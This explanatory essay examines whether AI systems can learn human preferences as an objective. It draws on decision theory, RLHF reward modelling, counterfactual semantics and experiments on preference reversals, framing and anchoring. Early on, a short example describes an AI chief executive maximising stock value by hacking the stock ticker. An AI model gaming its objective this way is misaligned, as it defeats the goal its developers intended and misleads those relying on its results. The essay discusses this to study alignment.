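# Learning human preferences as an objective for AI, and why counterfactual preferences can be ill-defined

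## Preferences, utility functions and counterfactual choices

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people would want it to. In preference learning, one proposed solution, developers collect evidence of what people prefer, fit a numerical objective to it, and have the system pursue that objective. Much of the field takes this approach for granted. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

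Learning human preferences as an objective for AI requires people to have preferences to learn. People mostly have preferences about everyday matters such as lunch, but it is far less clear that they have them about situations nobody has faced, and a capable AI system may well bring such situations about. Suppose a woman named Ruth has never thought about having her mind copied into a computer. The procedure becomes available, and an AI that manages her affairs has to decide whether to sign her up. There may be no answer to whether she would agree, however well the AI knows her.

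### Why learn an objective at all

The obvious alternative to learning human preferences is to write the objective by hand, but a powerful optimiser exploits whatever the writer left out. In an example from *Beyond the human training distribution*, developers train an AI chief executive to maximise its company's stock value, and one way for it to succeed is to hack the stock ticker. The developers can forbid that, but they then have to anticipate further loopholes.

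Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so perhaps it could pick out the right objective too. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post in an online series on the subject, describes the most demanding form of this idea, which is to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour and have an AI maximise it. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better-ranked outcomes. The goal is to do better than a system that imitates humans, which can at best match them. A system that maximises a function capturing what people care about could improve the world more than they could by themselves.

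The post offers this only as a definition of what an AI should do, not as a way to compute it, so it assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data include what a person would do in any simulated environment, however complicated, if given fake memories of the life that led there.

Surpassing humans also makes unfamiliar situations unavoidable. An imitator mostly needs to know what people do in the situations they get into, but a maximiser has to compare all the outcomes it could produce, many of which will be new. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. Suppose Ben communicates his values about tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise, and the AI interprets them all correctly. Ben will still never have shown any attitude towards a great many outcomes, including the use of new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe.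 The AI has to infer his values about these from the little evidence it has.

An AI that maximises a utility function over all outcomes can't simply leave novel things alone. Declining to sign Ruth up is also an outcome, and the function has to rank it above, below or equal to signing her up.

### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this notion is thin, because the ranking may stand for a disposition to choose, for liking one option more, or for an all-things-considered judgment. These can conflict. For example, Ruth might sign a consent form because a salesman is standing over her, while thinking that signing is a mistake.

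Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B" in the person's own ranking. Two conditions do most of the work in turning rankings into numbers:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If a person's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. One such function scores each option by the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as. Only the order of the scores matters, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

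An AI needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because its actions have uncertain results and it must weigh likely small gains against unlikely large losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by considering preferences over gambles. Their theorem requires a further condition called independence. This means that, for every C and every p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when a gamble giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as a gamble giving B with probability p and C otherwise. If Ruth prefers a stored copy of her mind to no copy, she should also prefer a coin flip between a stored copy and a holiday to a coin flip between no copy and the same holiday, because the holiday is equally likely in both. The theorem also requires continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as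 B.

Anyone whose preferences over gambles meet all these conditions ranks the gambles as if by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The utilities now reflect the strength of preferences, and only their zero point and unit are arbitrary. If a successful copy has utility 1, a botched copy has utility 0, and Ruth is indifferent between having no copy and a procedure with a 90% chance of success, then the utility of having no copy is 0.9. The theorem gives no reason to think that Ruth's preferences meet the conditions.

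She might not. Suppose she has three options: no copy, a copy in storage that nobody runs while she is alive, and a copy that runs alongside her from today. She prefers storage to nothing, since a backup does no harm. She prefers the running copy to the stored one, because keeping a mind on a shelf strikes her as a waste and possibly a cruelty. And she prefers no copy to the running copy, because she doesn't want a rival for her own life. A utility function u would then have to satisfy

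u(stored) > u(none), u(running) > u(stored), u(none) > u(running).

Put together, these make u(none) greater than itself, so no utility function fits. Preferences like this are incoherent: no single ranking fits them.

Ordinary preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison is sensible by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 on its red ball and ties on the rest, box 2 beats box 3 on its green ball, and box 3 beats box 1 on its blue ball. The cycle appears because a different feature decides each comparison, as in Ruth's case.

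The usual objection to cyclic preferences, known as the money pump argument, is that they make a person exploitable. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes, can trade A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that the collector will always pay for a preferred swap, whatever has happened before, so it doesn't apply to a collector who notices the pattern and stops paying. Even if the argument shows that the collector is irrational, it doesn't show which of her three preferences she should drop, and an AI would need to know that before it could assign her a utility function.

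### Choices, answers and reward models

The two broad ways to find out what someone prefers are to infer it from their choices (revealed preferences) and to ask them (stated preferences). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping all talk of mental states. His proposal was influential, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists have largely not gone that far.

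A person's choices can mislead an observer about their preferences. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a polite dinner guest, Erna, turns down the last apple in the basket and has no dessert. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange, but an observer who saw only the refusal would conclude that she prefers no dessert to an apple. For some options, there are no choices to observe. Nobody has ever accepted or refused a mind copy, so Ruth's answers are the only direct evidence a learner can get of her view of it.

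Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, relies on stated preferences. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes two or more responses to the same request, and annotators, people paid to judge such outputs, say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a number, so that the responses annotators favour tend to get higher numbers.
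3. Developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its responses score highly on the reward model.

The second step needs a rule linking numbers to choices, and the rule has to allow for annotators who waver and disagree. The common one is the Bradley–Terry formula, where rA and rB are the rewards of responses A and B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people choose A 50% of the time when both options have equal rewards, about 73% of the time when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of human choice in the field. In this model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the better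 option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. With two options and β = 1, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

So the formula treats every departure from the best option as noise around a ranking. It can't fit Ruth's cycle. If she picks storage over nothing, the running copy over storage, and nothing over the running copy, each 73% of the time and over equally many trials, each of the three reward differences would have to be 1. But the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts 50% for every choice. The model would assign the same rewards to someone who was indifferent between the options, and to someone who couldn't rank them and picked at random.

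A reward model also assigns a score to responses and situations that no annotator has compared. Because that score comes from the fitted function, it is not evidence that anybody has a preference about them.

### What makes "she would agree" true

A counterfactual preference is what a person would prefer in a situation that has not arisen, or if she were different, for example better informed. The claim that Ruth would agree to the copy if someone asked her is about a situation that has not arisen, which raises the question of what in the actual world could make it true.

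The most popular philosophical answer comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who developed it around 1970. Consider the possible situations in which someone does ask Ruth, and keep those that are closest to actuality, meaning those that differ from it no more than they need to. Wizards and sudden changes of personality are out. On Lewis's account "if someone asked her, she would agree" is true when she agrees in all of the closest situations. (Lewis denied that there is always a closest situation. If a one-inch line were longer than an inch, how much longer would it be? His official version requires only that some situation where she is asked and agrees be closer than any where she is asked and refuses. For Ruth this changes nothing.)

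Now suppose Ruth's answer differs among the closest situations. In one, a doctor raises the subject at a routine appointment, Ruth thinks of her grandmother's dementia, and she says yes. In another, a friend brings it up over dinner, with a story about a company that worked its copies without rest, and she says no. Both situations are equally close to the actual one. On Lewis's account, it is then false that she would agree and also false that she would refuse, and we can truly say only that she might do either.

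Lewis's own illustration, borrowed from W. V. Quine, was the question of whether Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French if the two composers had been compatriots. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* describes the underlying intuition that there seems to be no good reason to count the world where both are Italian as closer than the world where both are French, or the reverse.

Stalnaker kept a principle that Lewis gave up, that either she would agree or she would refuse. He explained the hard cases as vagueness in the word "closest", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*. Each precise reading of the word selects a single closest situation, so each makes one of the two claims true. In the hard cases, different readings make different claims true, so "she would agree" has no determinate truth value, even though "she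 would agree or she would refuse" is true on every reading.

A decent argument for Stalnaker's side starts with a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Most people say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if flipped. But if the heads situations and the tails situations are equally close, Lewis's account makes "it would have landed heads" false, and it is odd to give a 50% chance to a plain falsehood. The dispute is still open, and it affects how to read an AI's report of a 60% chance that Ruth would agree. A Lewisian should take this to mean that she agrees in about 60% of the relevant situations, while a follower of Stalnaker can take it as a degree of confidence in the claim itself. On either account, it is not determinately true that she would agree. Her supposed preference is ill-defined because there is no fact for the AI to learn that settles a single answer.

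The argument about Ruth need not make every counterfactual preference ill-defined. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, including "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally", because quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance that all the air would tunnel out of the room. By that standard, nobody has any counterfactual preferences, and Ruth's case is nothing special. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies, including Karen Lewis's, that everyday contexts exclude such remote possibilities as irrelevant. I don't see how that reply helps with Ruth's case, since the doctor and the friend are both ordinary. By contrast, she would choose a glass of water over a glass of bleach in every situation worth considering.

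 Claims about what people would prefer run from that kind to Ruth's, depending on how far the answer varies across ordinary ways of asking.

Describing the situation in more detail is of limited help, because added detail can reverse a counterfactual. If I were an Olympic athlete I would have won the race, but if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg I would not. Similarly, Ruth might agree when asked, but not when asked by a company she distrusts. With the unlimited simulations of ambitious value learning, an AI could describe every situation completely and see what she does in each. She would agree in some and not in others, and somebody would still have to decide which situations count.

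A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* raised the related objection that a person given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so watching her in simulated lives can't yield one consistent utility function. The reply in the thread was to start from the person as she is now, with her real memories, and simulate only from there. That narrows the range of simulated lives, but her values may still depend on which arguments she hears next. Other proposals give special weight to situations in which she knows more and has thought for longer, but this also requires deciding which situations count.

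### Four conditions behind a missing answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps in a person's ranking by whether she could fill them in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. Before anyone asks Ruth about the copy, her ranking might have any of these three kinds of gap, or it might be incoherent.

She may have a preference that nobody, including her, knows yet. Suppose she firmly believes that making a second person with her memories would wrong that person, and that nothing she could gain would outweigh the wrong. She has never applied this belief to mind copying, but it implies that she would reject copying, and she would reach that answer however she carefully reasoned about it. An AI could learn this preference by asking her, or by learning her other views and inferring it. Of the four conditions, only this one is purely a problem of gathering data.

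If her preferences are incoherent, as in the cycle of stored, running and no copies, more data will only confirm the cycle. To get a ranking, someone has to declare one of her preferences a mistake. That requires a normative assumption about what counts as a person's preference and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

A person has incomplete preferences when she can't rank some pairs of options and doesn't consider them equally good either. Ruth may have no way of weighing a chance of outliving her body against a threat to her sense of who she is. The encyclopedia's example is a person who can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Collins explains in *Rationality* that this differs from indifference, because an indifferent person can flip a coin and be equally satisfied with either result. A small bribe helps to tell the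 two apart. If Ruth was indifferent, she will choose the copy once a hundred dollars is added to it, but if she couldn't rank the options, she probably still can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental work from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps in their preferences. A questionnaire that forces a choice will hide these gaps, because it records an answer whether or not the person can rank the options.

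Finally, asking someone what they want may create the preference. Ruth had no view until the doctor asked, but she thought about it for ten minutes and now has a view and means it. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and experiments in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another suggest that it happens even with small sums of money. Robert Nozick wrote of deliberation: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." A preference reached this way is no less legitimate, and once Ruth has decided, an AI has good reason to respect her decision. But the AI can't act beforehand on the grounds that she wanted this all along, since a different conversation would have left her wanting something else. More questioning wouldn't uncover an earlier preference, because there was none, and each new conversation may change the view she has now.

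A single yes from Ruth is compatible with all four conditions. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask in several ways, compare every pair of options and try the hundred dollars. By then, Ruth would have thought about mind copying much more than she had at the start.

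## Choosing between two bets and pricing the same bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students about the same bets in two ways, and most of the students contradicted themselves. Small bets are much easier to consider than mind copying, because a person can see everything relevant at a glance and an experimenter can ask about a bet in several ways without changing how she thinks about her life. If people have settled preferences about unfamiliar options, this seems like a good place to find them.

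The bets came in pairs. One bet in each pair was safer, with a high chance of winning a modest amount, and the other was riskier, with a lower chance of winning a larger amount. One of the pairs was:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

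0.99 × $4 - 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

0.33 × $16 - 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they had to imagine owning a ticket to play it and name the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

The students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 (73%) then asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. This pattern is called preference reversal. The opposite mistake, choosing the riskier bet and then asking more for the safer one, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

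The students seem to have cared which bet they got, rather than answering more or less at random. They had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they had picked the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't.

Nobody in that experiment played the bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel. After a student named his price for a bet, the experimenter spun the wheel to get a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the counteroffer, and otherwise he played it. This gave him a good reason to price honestly, because his price decided only whether he sold, not how much he got, so exaggerating could only lose him a good sale. The students made every choice and named every price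 three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Six of them still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more reversed some of the time.

### Gamblers in Las Vegas

Students playing for small sums might not be typical of people who gamble seriously. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972, published as a journal article in 1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in downtown Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and players bought the chips with their own money. A full game took one to four hours, and 44 people finished one, including seven dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Most played for 5 or 10 cents a chip, but the biggest winner left with $83.50 and the biggest loser was down $82.75.

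The casino gamblers reversed about as often as the students in the first experiment:

| Experiment | Participants | Priced the riskier bet higher after choosing the safer one | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the riskier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary play | 173 students | 83% of choices | 6% of choices |
| Buying prices, imaginary play | 66 students | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real play | 14 students | 56% | 11% |
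| Selling prices, casino | 44 gamblers | 81% | 10% |

There is a fairly dull explanation for the casino figure, which is that gamblers like to gamble. They might ask high prices because they want to keep their bets and play them. To check this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included bets with negative expected value, which players would pay to get rid of. Someone who wanted to play as much as possible would offer very little to avoid a bad bet. The players did the reverse with the riskier bad bets and offered too much to escape them. In 76% of the cases where they had chosen the riskier of two bad bets, they then priced it as the worse one. (This figure leaves out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers about bad bets, in which a player would pay to avoid one bet but not the other.)

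Alternatively, people might have one ranking and sometimes slip when they report it, which is roughly what the Bradley–Terry formula assumes about annotators. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this on the data from their three student experiments. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, and suppose it is the same in both tasks, with some fixed rate of slips in each. The observed frequencies then imply that p(1 - p) is 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. But p(1 - p) can never be more than 0.25, so no rate of slips could have produced these results.

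### Why no utility function gives both answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one of the students who played for real. All three times he was given the choice, he had picked a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. (Each bet also carried a small loss.) His final selling prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one.

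Suppose a utility function U assigns a number to every bet and every sum of points, and that more points always get a higher number. Then:

1. He chose the safer bet, so U(safer) > U(riskier).
2. He would sell the riskier bet for 550 points and no less, so U(riskier) = U(550).
3. He would sell the safer bet for 400 points and no less, so U(safer) = U(400).
4. More points are better, so U(550) > U(400), and therefore U(riskier) > U(safer).

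Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other. The derivation doesn't use probabilities, so the contradiction remains even if he is unusually cautious or misjudges the odds.

It does assume that his choice and his prices reflect the same ranking. This assumption is called procedure invariance, which means that a person's ranking of two options should not depend on how it is elicited. Learning a utility function from a mixture of choices, prices and ratings requires procedure invariance to hold, at least roughly.

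The argument doesn't fully apply to buying prices. Paying to play a bet changes how much you stand to win or lose overall, so some utility functions allow reversals. Yet reversals were less common with buying prices than with selling prices, where the theory rules them out.

The student's answers also expose him to a money pump. The experimenter sells him the riskier bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safer bet, which he likes better, and buys that back for 400. He has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more changed theirs only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted their answers reflected how they really felt.

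Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. One student defended his price for a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning by pointing out that it was less than half the possible winnings. In the first experiment, selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while those for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below it. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they compare the bets in some other way.

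### Economists try to explain it away

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed ways in which the earlier results could be misleading, such as weak incentives, confused participants, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, whom participants might expect to deceive them. They then ran experiments that controlled for these problems and still found preference reversals. Collins and James (2015) also describe the phenomenon as robust to these changes of method.

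It was still unclear whether people who reversed had cyclic preferences, like Ruth's over the stored copy, the running copy and no copy, or made consistent choices but set prices that didn't match them. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* by having people also choose between each bet and a sure sum of money.

Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet, but prices it at $3 and the riskier bet at $7. She then chooses between $5 and each bet. If she takes the riskier bet over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she takes the $5 both times, her choices are consistent, and she has overpriced the riskier bet, since she said it was worth $7 and then chose $5 over it. About 10% of the reversals were cycles. About two-thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet alone, and the rest involved underpricing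 the safer bet, with or without overpricing the riskier one.

So most reversals are failures of procedure invariance rather than of transitivity. That is encouraging for anyone training an AI on comparisons, who could trust choices and discard prices, but doing so requires a normative assumption about which of her answers is the mistake. The term "overpricing" already assumes that her choices are correct. The data are equally compatible with her having priced the riskier bet correctly and been too timid when she chose.

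Choices, like prices, can fail to reflect some features of a bet. In the experiment with buying prices, Lichtenstein and Slovic varied the bets across 49 pairs. The relative size of the two possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose, but not how they priced one bet relative to the other. The relative size of the two possible wins affected prices but was almost uncorrelated with choices (-0.03). It's hard to argue that one procedure measures what people care about and the other just adds error. An economic rule that ranks one option above another only when a person's choices don't conflict would leave many of these pairs unranked if it counted prices as choices.

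### The 600 lives

It would be convenient if choices, at least, always gave the same answer. In a famous problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

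72% chose the first. Another group read the same story, but with different descriptions of the programmes:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

Only 22% chose the first. The two groups faced the same options, because if 200 out of 600 people are saved, 400 die. This is a failure of invariance to description, since both groups made a plain choice and only the wording changed.

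This finding has been replicated, unlike many well-known findings in psychology. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, as part of the Many Labs replication project, and found an effect roughly half the original size. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the descriptions aren't equivalent. This could account for some of the effect.

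People sometimes have a view about which of their own conflicting answers to keep. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) includes an email exchange in which Kahneman described informal observations of this. He asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes when asked about the cash. People asked about the cash first said yes to both questions. Kahneman took this to mean that people trusted their answer about the cash more.

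There was no such pattern with the 600 lives. People who saw that they had contradicted themselves were "dumbfounded", in Kahneman's word, and neither description seemed to them a better guide to what they wanted. These were casual observations, not an experiment, but they suggest that an AI could ask the theatregoer which answer she stands by, while asking the same thing about the 600 lives might not get a useful answer.

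### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

The best defence of stable preferences is compatible with nearly all of this evidence. Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had failed to explain reversals away, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden explains it, the hypothesis is that each person has coherent preferences but doesn't automatically act on them. Various biases affect people's answers when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough practice and incentive to get it right, they arrive at considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences.

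This is quite plausible. Hardly anyone has experience stating a minimum selling price for a lottery ticket, and nine of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers when they saw the inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such inconsistencies once they notice them, although Kahneman later criticised Plott for assuming that people always have an underlying rational preference.

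There is also experimental evidence for this, reviewed in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007). In 1990, Chu and Chu put people through real money pumps whenever they reversed. The participants quickly stopped reversing, and the lesson carried over to new bets. In 2003, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that it carried over even to imaginary gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly lowered their prices for the riskier option, which fits the finding that overpricing causes most reversals.

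Money pumps are an unusual kind of practice, though. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet anyone who exploits their inconsistencies so openly, except in confidence tricks. Ordinary markets would be a fairer test. In Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), people repeatedly offered their bets for sale in an auction where the person asking the least sold at the second-lowest asking price. Reversals became less lopsided and somewhat less frequent.

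But the auction could have produced this result without anyone discovering a preference. People who are unsure what a bet is worth to them may move their asking price towards the last market price. In this kind of auction the market price is usually below the typical asking price, so this lowers asking prices. Prices for the riskier bets can fall the most, because a bet with a big prize can plausibly be worth a wide range of sums, and those lower prices reduce reversals. Cox and Grether's participants did adjust their asking prices towards earlier market prices.

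Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets with controls for this copying. The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up shrank with repetition, as Plott would predict, but preference reversals did not decrease. Other researchers have found that arbitrary first valuations can also survive repeated markets. So the hypothesis seems to be right about some inconsistencies and wrong, or at least unproven, about preference reversals.

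### Situations faced once or never

Even if practice reveals stable preferences, it has to be practice at the right thing. *Preference Discovery*, a paper on how people learn what they like, distinguishes learning about one's own tastes from learning about objective circumstances. Someone who takes part in ten auctions may learn that exaggerating doesn't help her, but this doesn't teach her how much she would enjoy what is for sale. Loomes and colleagues similarly separate repeated markets from repeated consumption. Market feedback helps a bidder only if she already has some underlying valuation to correct her bids towards.

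People can sometimes draw on past experience for a decision they make only once. A man about to have his only knee operation has been in pain and spent weeks stuck at home before, and he may be able to work out what he wants from those experiences, so Plott's hypothesis could reasonably cover him. It is much harder to see how it covers Ruth, who can't try out life with a running copy a dozen times before deciding whether to have the first one made. She could practise on bets until she was immune to money pumps, but this would only teach her to be consistent, and there is more than one way to be consistent. The student with the roulette bets could have removed his reversal by cutting his price for the riskier bet to 350 points or by switching his choice. Either would stop the money pump, but the two changes rank the bets in opposite orders.

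For a situation that nobody will ever face, the discovered preference is itself counterfactual, because it is what the person would want after enough practice and feedback. If different practice would lead Ruth to different stable answers, the hypothesis gives an AI no way to choose between them.

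## Putting a first price on an unfamiliar experience

A person's prices can be perfectly consistent with one another even if her first price was arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec ran six experiments in which this seems to have happened, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003).

The experiments used anchoring, the tendency of a person's answer to move towards a number she has just considered, even an irrelevant one. In the first experiment, 55 MBA students looked at six products with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, a student said whether she would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number ($34 for a number ending in 34), and then named the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. If the second answer was used, a random draw set the price, as it had for the bets on the roulette wheel.

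Social security numbers have nothing to do with taste in wine, yet students with high ones offered far more. These are average offers for four of the products:

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

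Students with the highest numbers offered more for the average wine than students with the lowest numbers offered for the rare one. But the prices within each row make sense, since nearly everyone priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that a person's first valuation follows an arbitrary number, and she then prices better or larger versions sensibly relative to that valuation.

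### A noise with no market price

The students may not have known what a trackball costs, so they could have taken any number as a hint about its price. The next experiments used something that nobody sells and that people could sample beforehand. At MIT, 132 people, nearly all of them students, heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. One group had to consider hearing it again for 10 cents, another for 50 cents, and a third was given no price. Each person then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and did this nine times. Whenever a randomly drawn price was higher than the one they had named, they received the drawn price and heard the noise.

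The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Average prices rose with the length of the noise, from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 66 cents for 60 seconds, in similar proportions in every group. The groups showed no sign of converging over the nine rounds. Because of its higher prices, the 50-cent group sold fewer hearings and earned $1.53 on average, against $2.16 for the 10-cent group.

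In another experiment, with noises ten times as long and anchors made from three digits of the social security number, 90 students showed the same pattern. Some of them priced the shortest noise first and others the longest:

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

The two opening prices, $3.78 and $5.16, were fairly close, although one noise was six times as long as the other. Each group then adjusted its later prices up or down from its own opening price. As a result, the students who began with the shortest noise asked for more money for five minutes of noise than the others did for ten.

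Ariely and colleagues tested whether later anchors count for as much as earlier ones, as they should if people treat an anchor as information about a fair price. They played 44 students three different noises, with anchors of either 10, 50 and then 90 cents or the same numbers in reverse. For the third noise, students who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. The first anchor had more influence than the latest one, even though it had come with a different noise.

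Bidding in a market didn't remove the anchor's effect either. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid the payment they wanted for hearing the noise, and the three lowest bidders heard it and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group drew closer together, but groups that had started with a 10-cent anchor stayed well below those that had started with a dollar. The students who heard the noise received an average of 8 cents per noise in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Someone who saw the bids draw together in only one group could easily have concluded that its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

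Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she is first asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, her range doesn't settle the answer, but she has to give one. Suppose she says yes. She remembers this, and must then price the rare wine above $25 to be consistent. On this account, her preferences between wine and money were incomplete, but only within limits. She would have refused to pay $40 for the average wine whatever her social security number.

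It's also possible that the anchors affected only how people translated the experience into money, not how unpleasant they found it. After the experiment with the longer noises, students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by seconds or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking.

That explanation is incomplete, because the last experiment involved no prices. In Berkeley, 59 people chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. The rate at which people traded one unpleasant experience for another was therefore arbitrary, even without money involved.

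### Paying for poetry, or being paid to listen

Everyone agreed that the noise was unpleasant, but in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) looked for an experience that people couldn't even classify as good or bad. The title refers to the scene in Mark Twain's novel where Tom makes whitewashing a fence look like such a privilege that his friends pay him to let them do it.

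They asked 75 students in Ariely's marketing class whether they would pay $2 to hear him read Walt Whitman aloud for 15 minutes, and 71 others whether they would attend if someone paid them $2. Then everyone learned that the reading was free. In the first group, 35% wanted to hear when and where it would take place, compared with 8% in the second.

In a second study, researchers asked half the students whether they would pay $10 to hear ten minutes of poetry, and the other half whether they would listen if paid $10. The students then priced shorter readings. According to Ariely, the first half offered between $1 and about $4 to attend, and the second half demanded between $1 and $5. Both halves gave higher figures for longer readings. Seen alone, the first half's answers would have looked like sensible prices for a pleasure, and the second half's like sensible prices for a nuisance.

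The students could have taken the question as a clue about how good the reading would be, so in a third study they heard a minute of it first. Both questions appeared on the same sheet, and the last digit of each student's social security number determined which one they answered. Everybody then filled in the same list of prices, from receiving $10 to paying $10. Of those who had considered paying, 49% would attend for free, against 9% of those who had considered being paid. The question therefore changed whether many students would attend without being paid, although the average valuation was negative in both groups, at -$1.13 and -$4.46.

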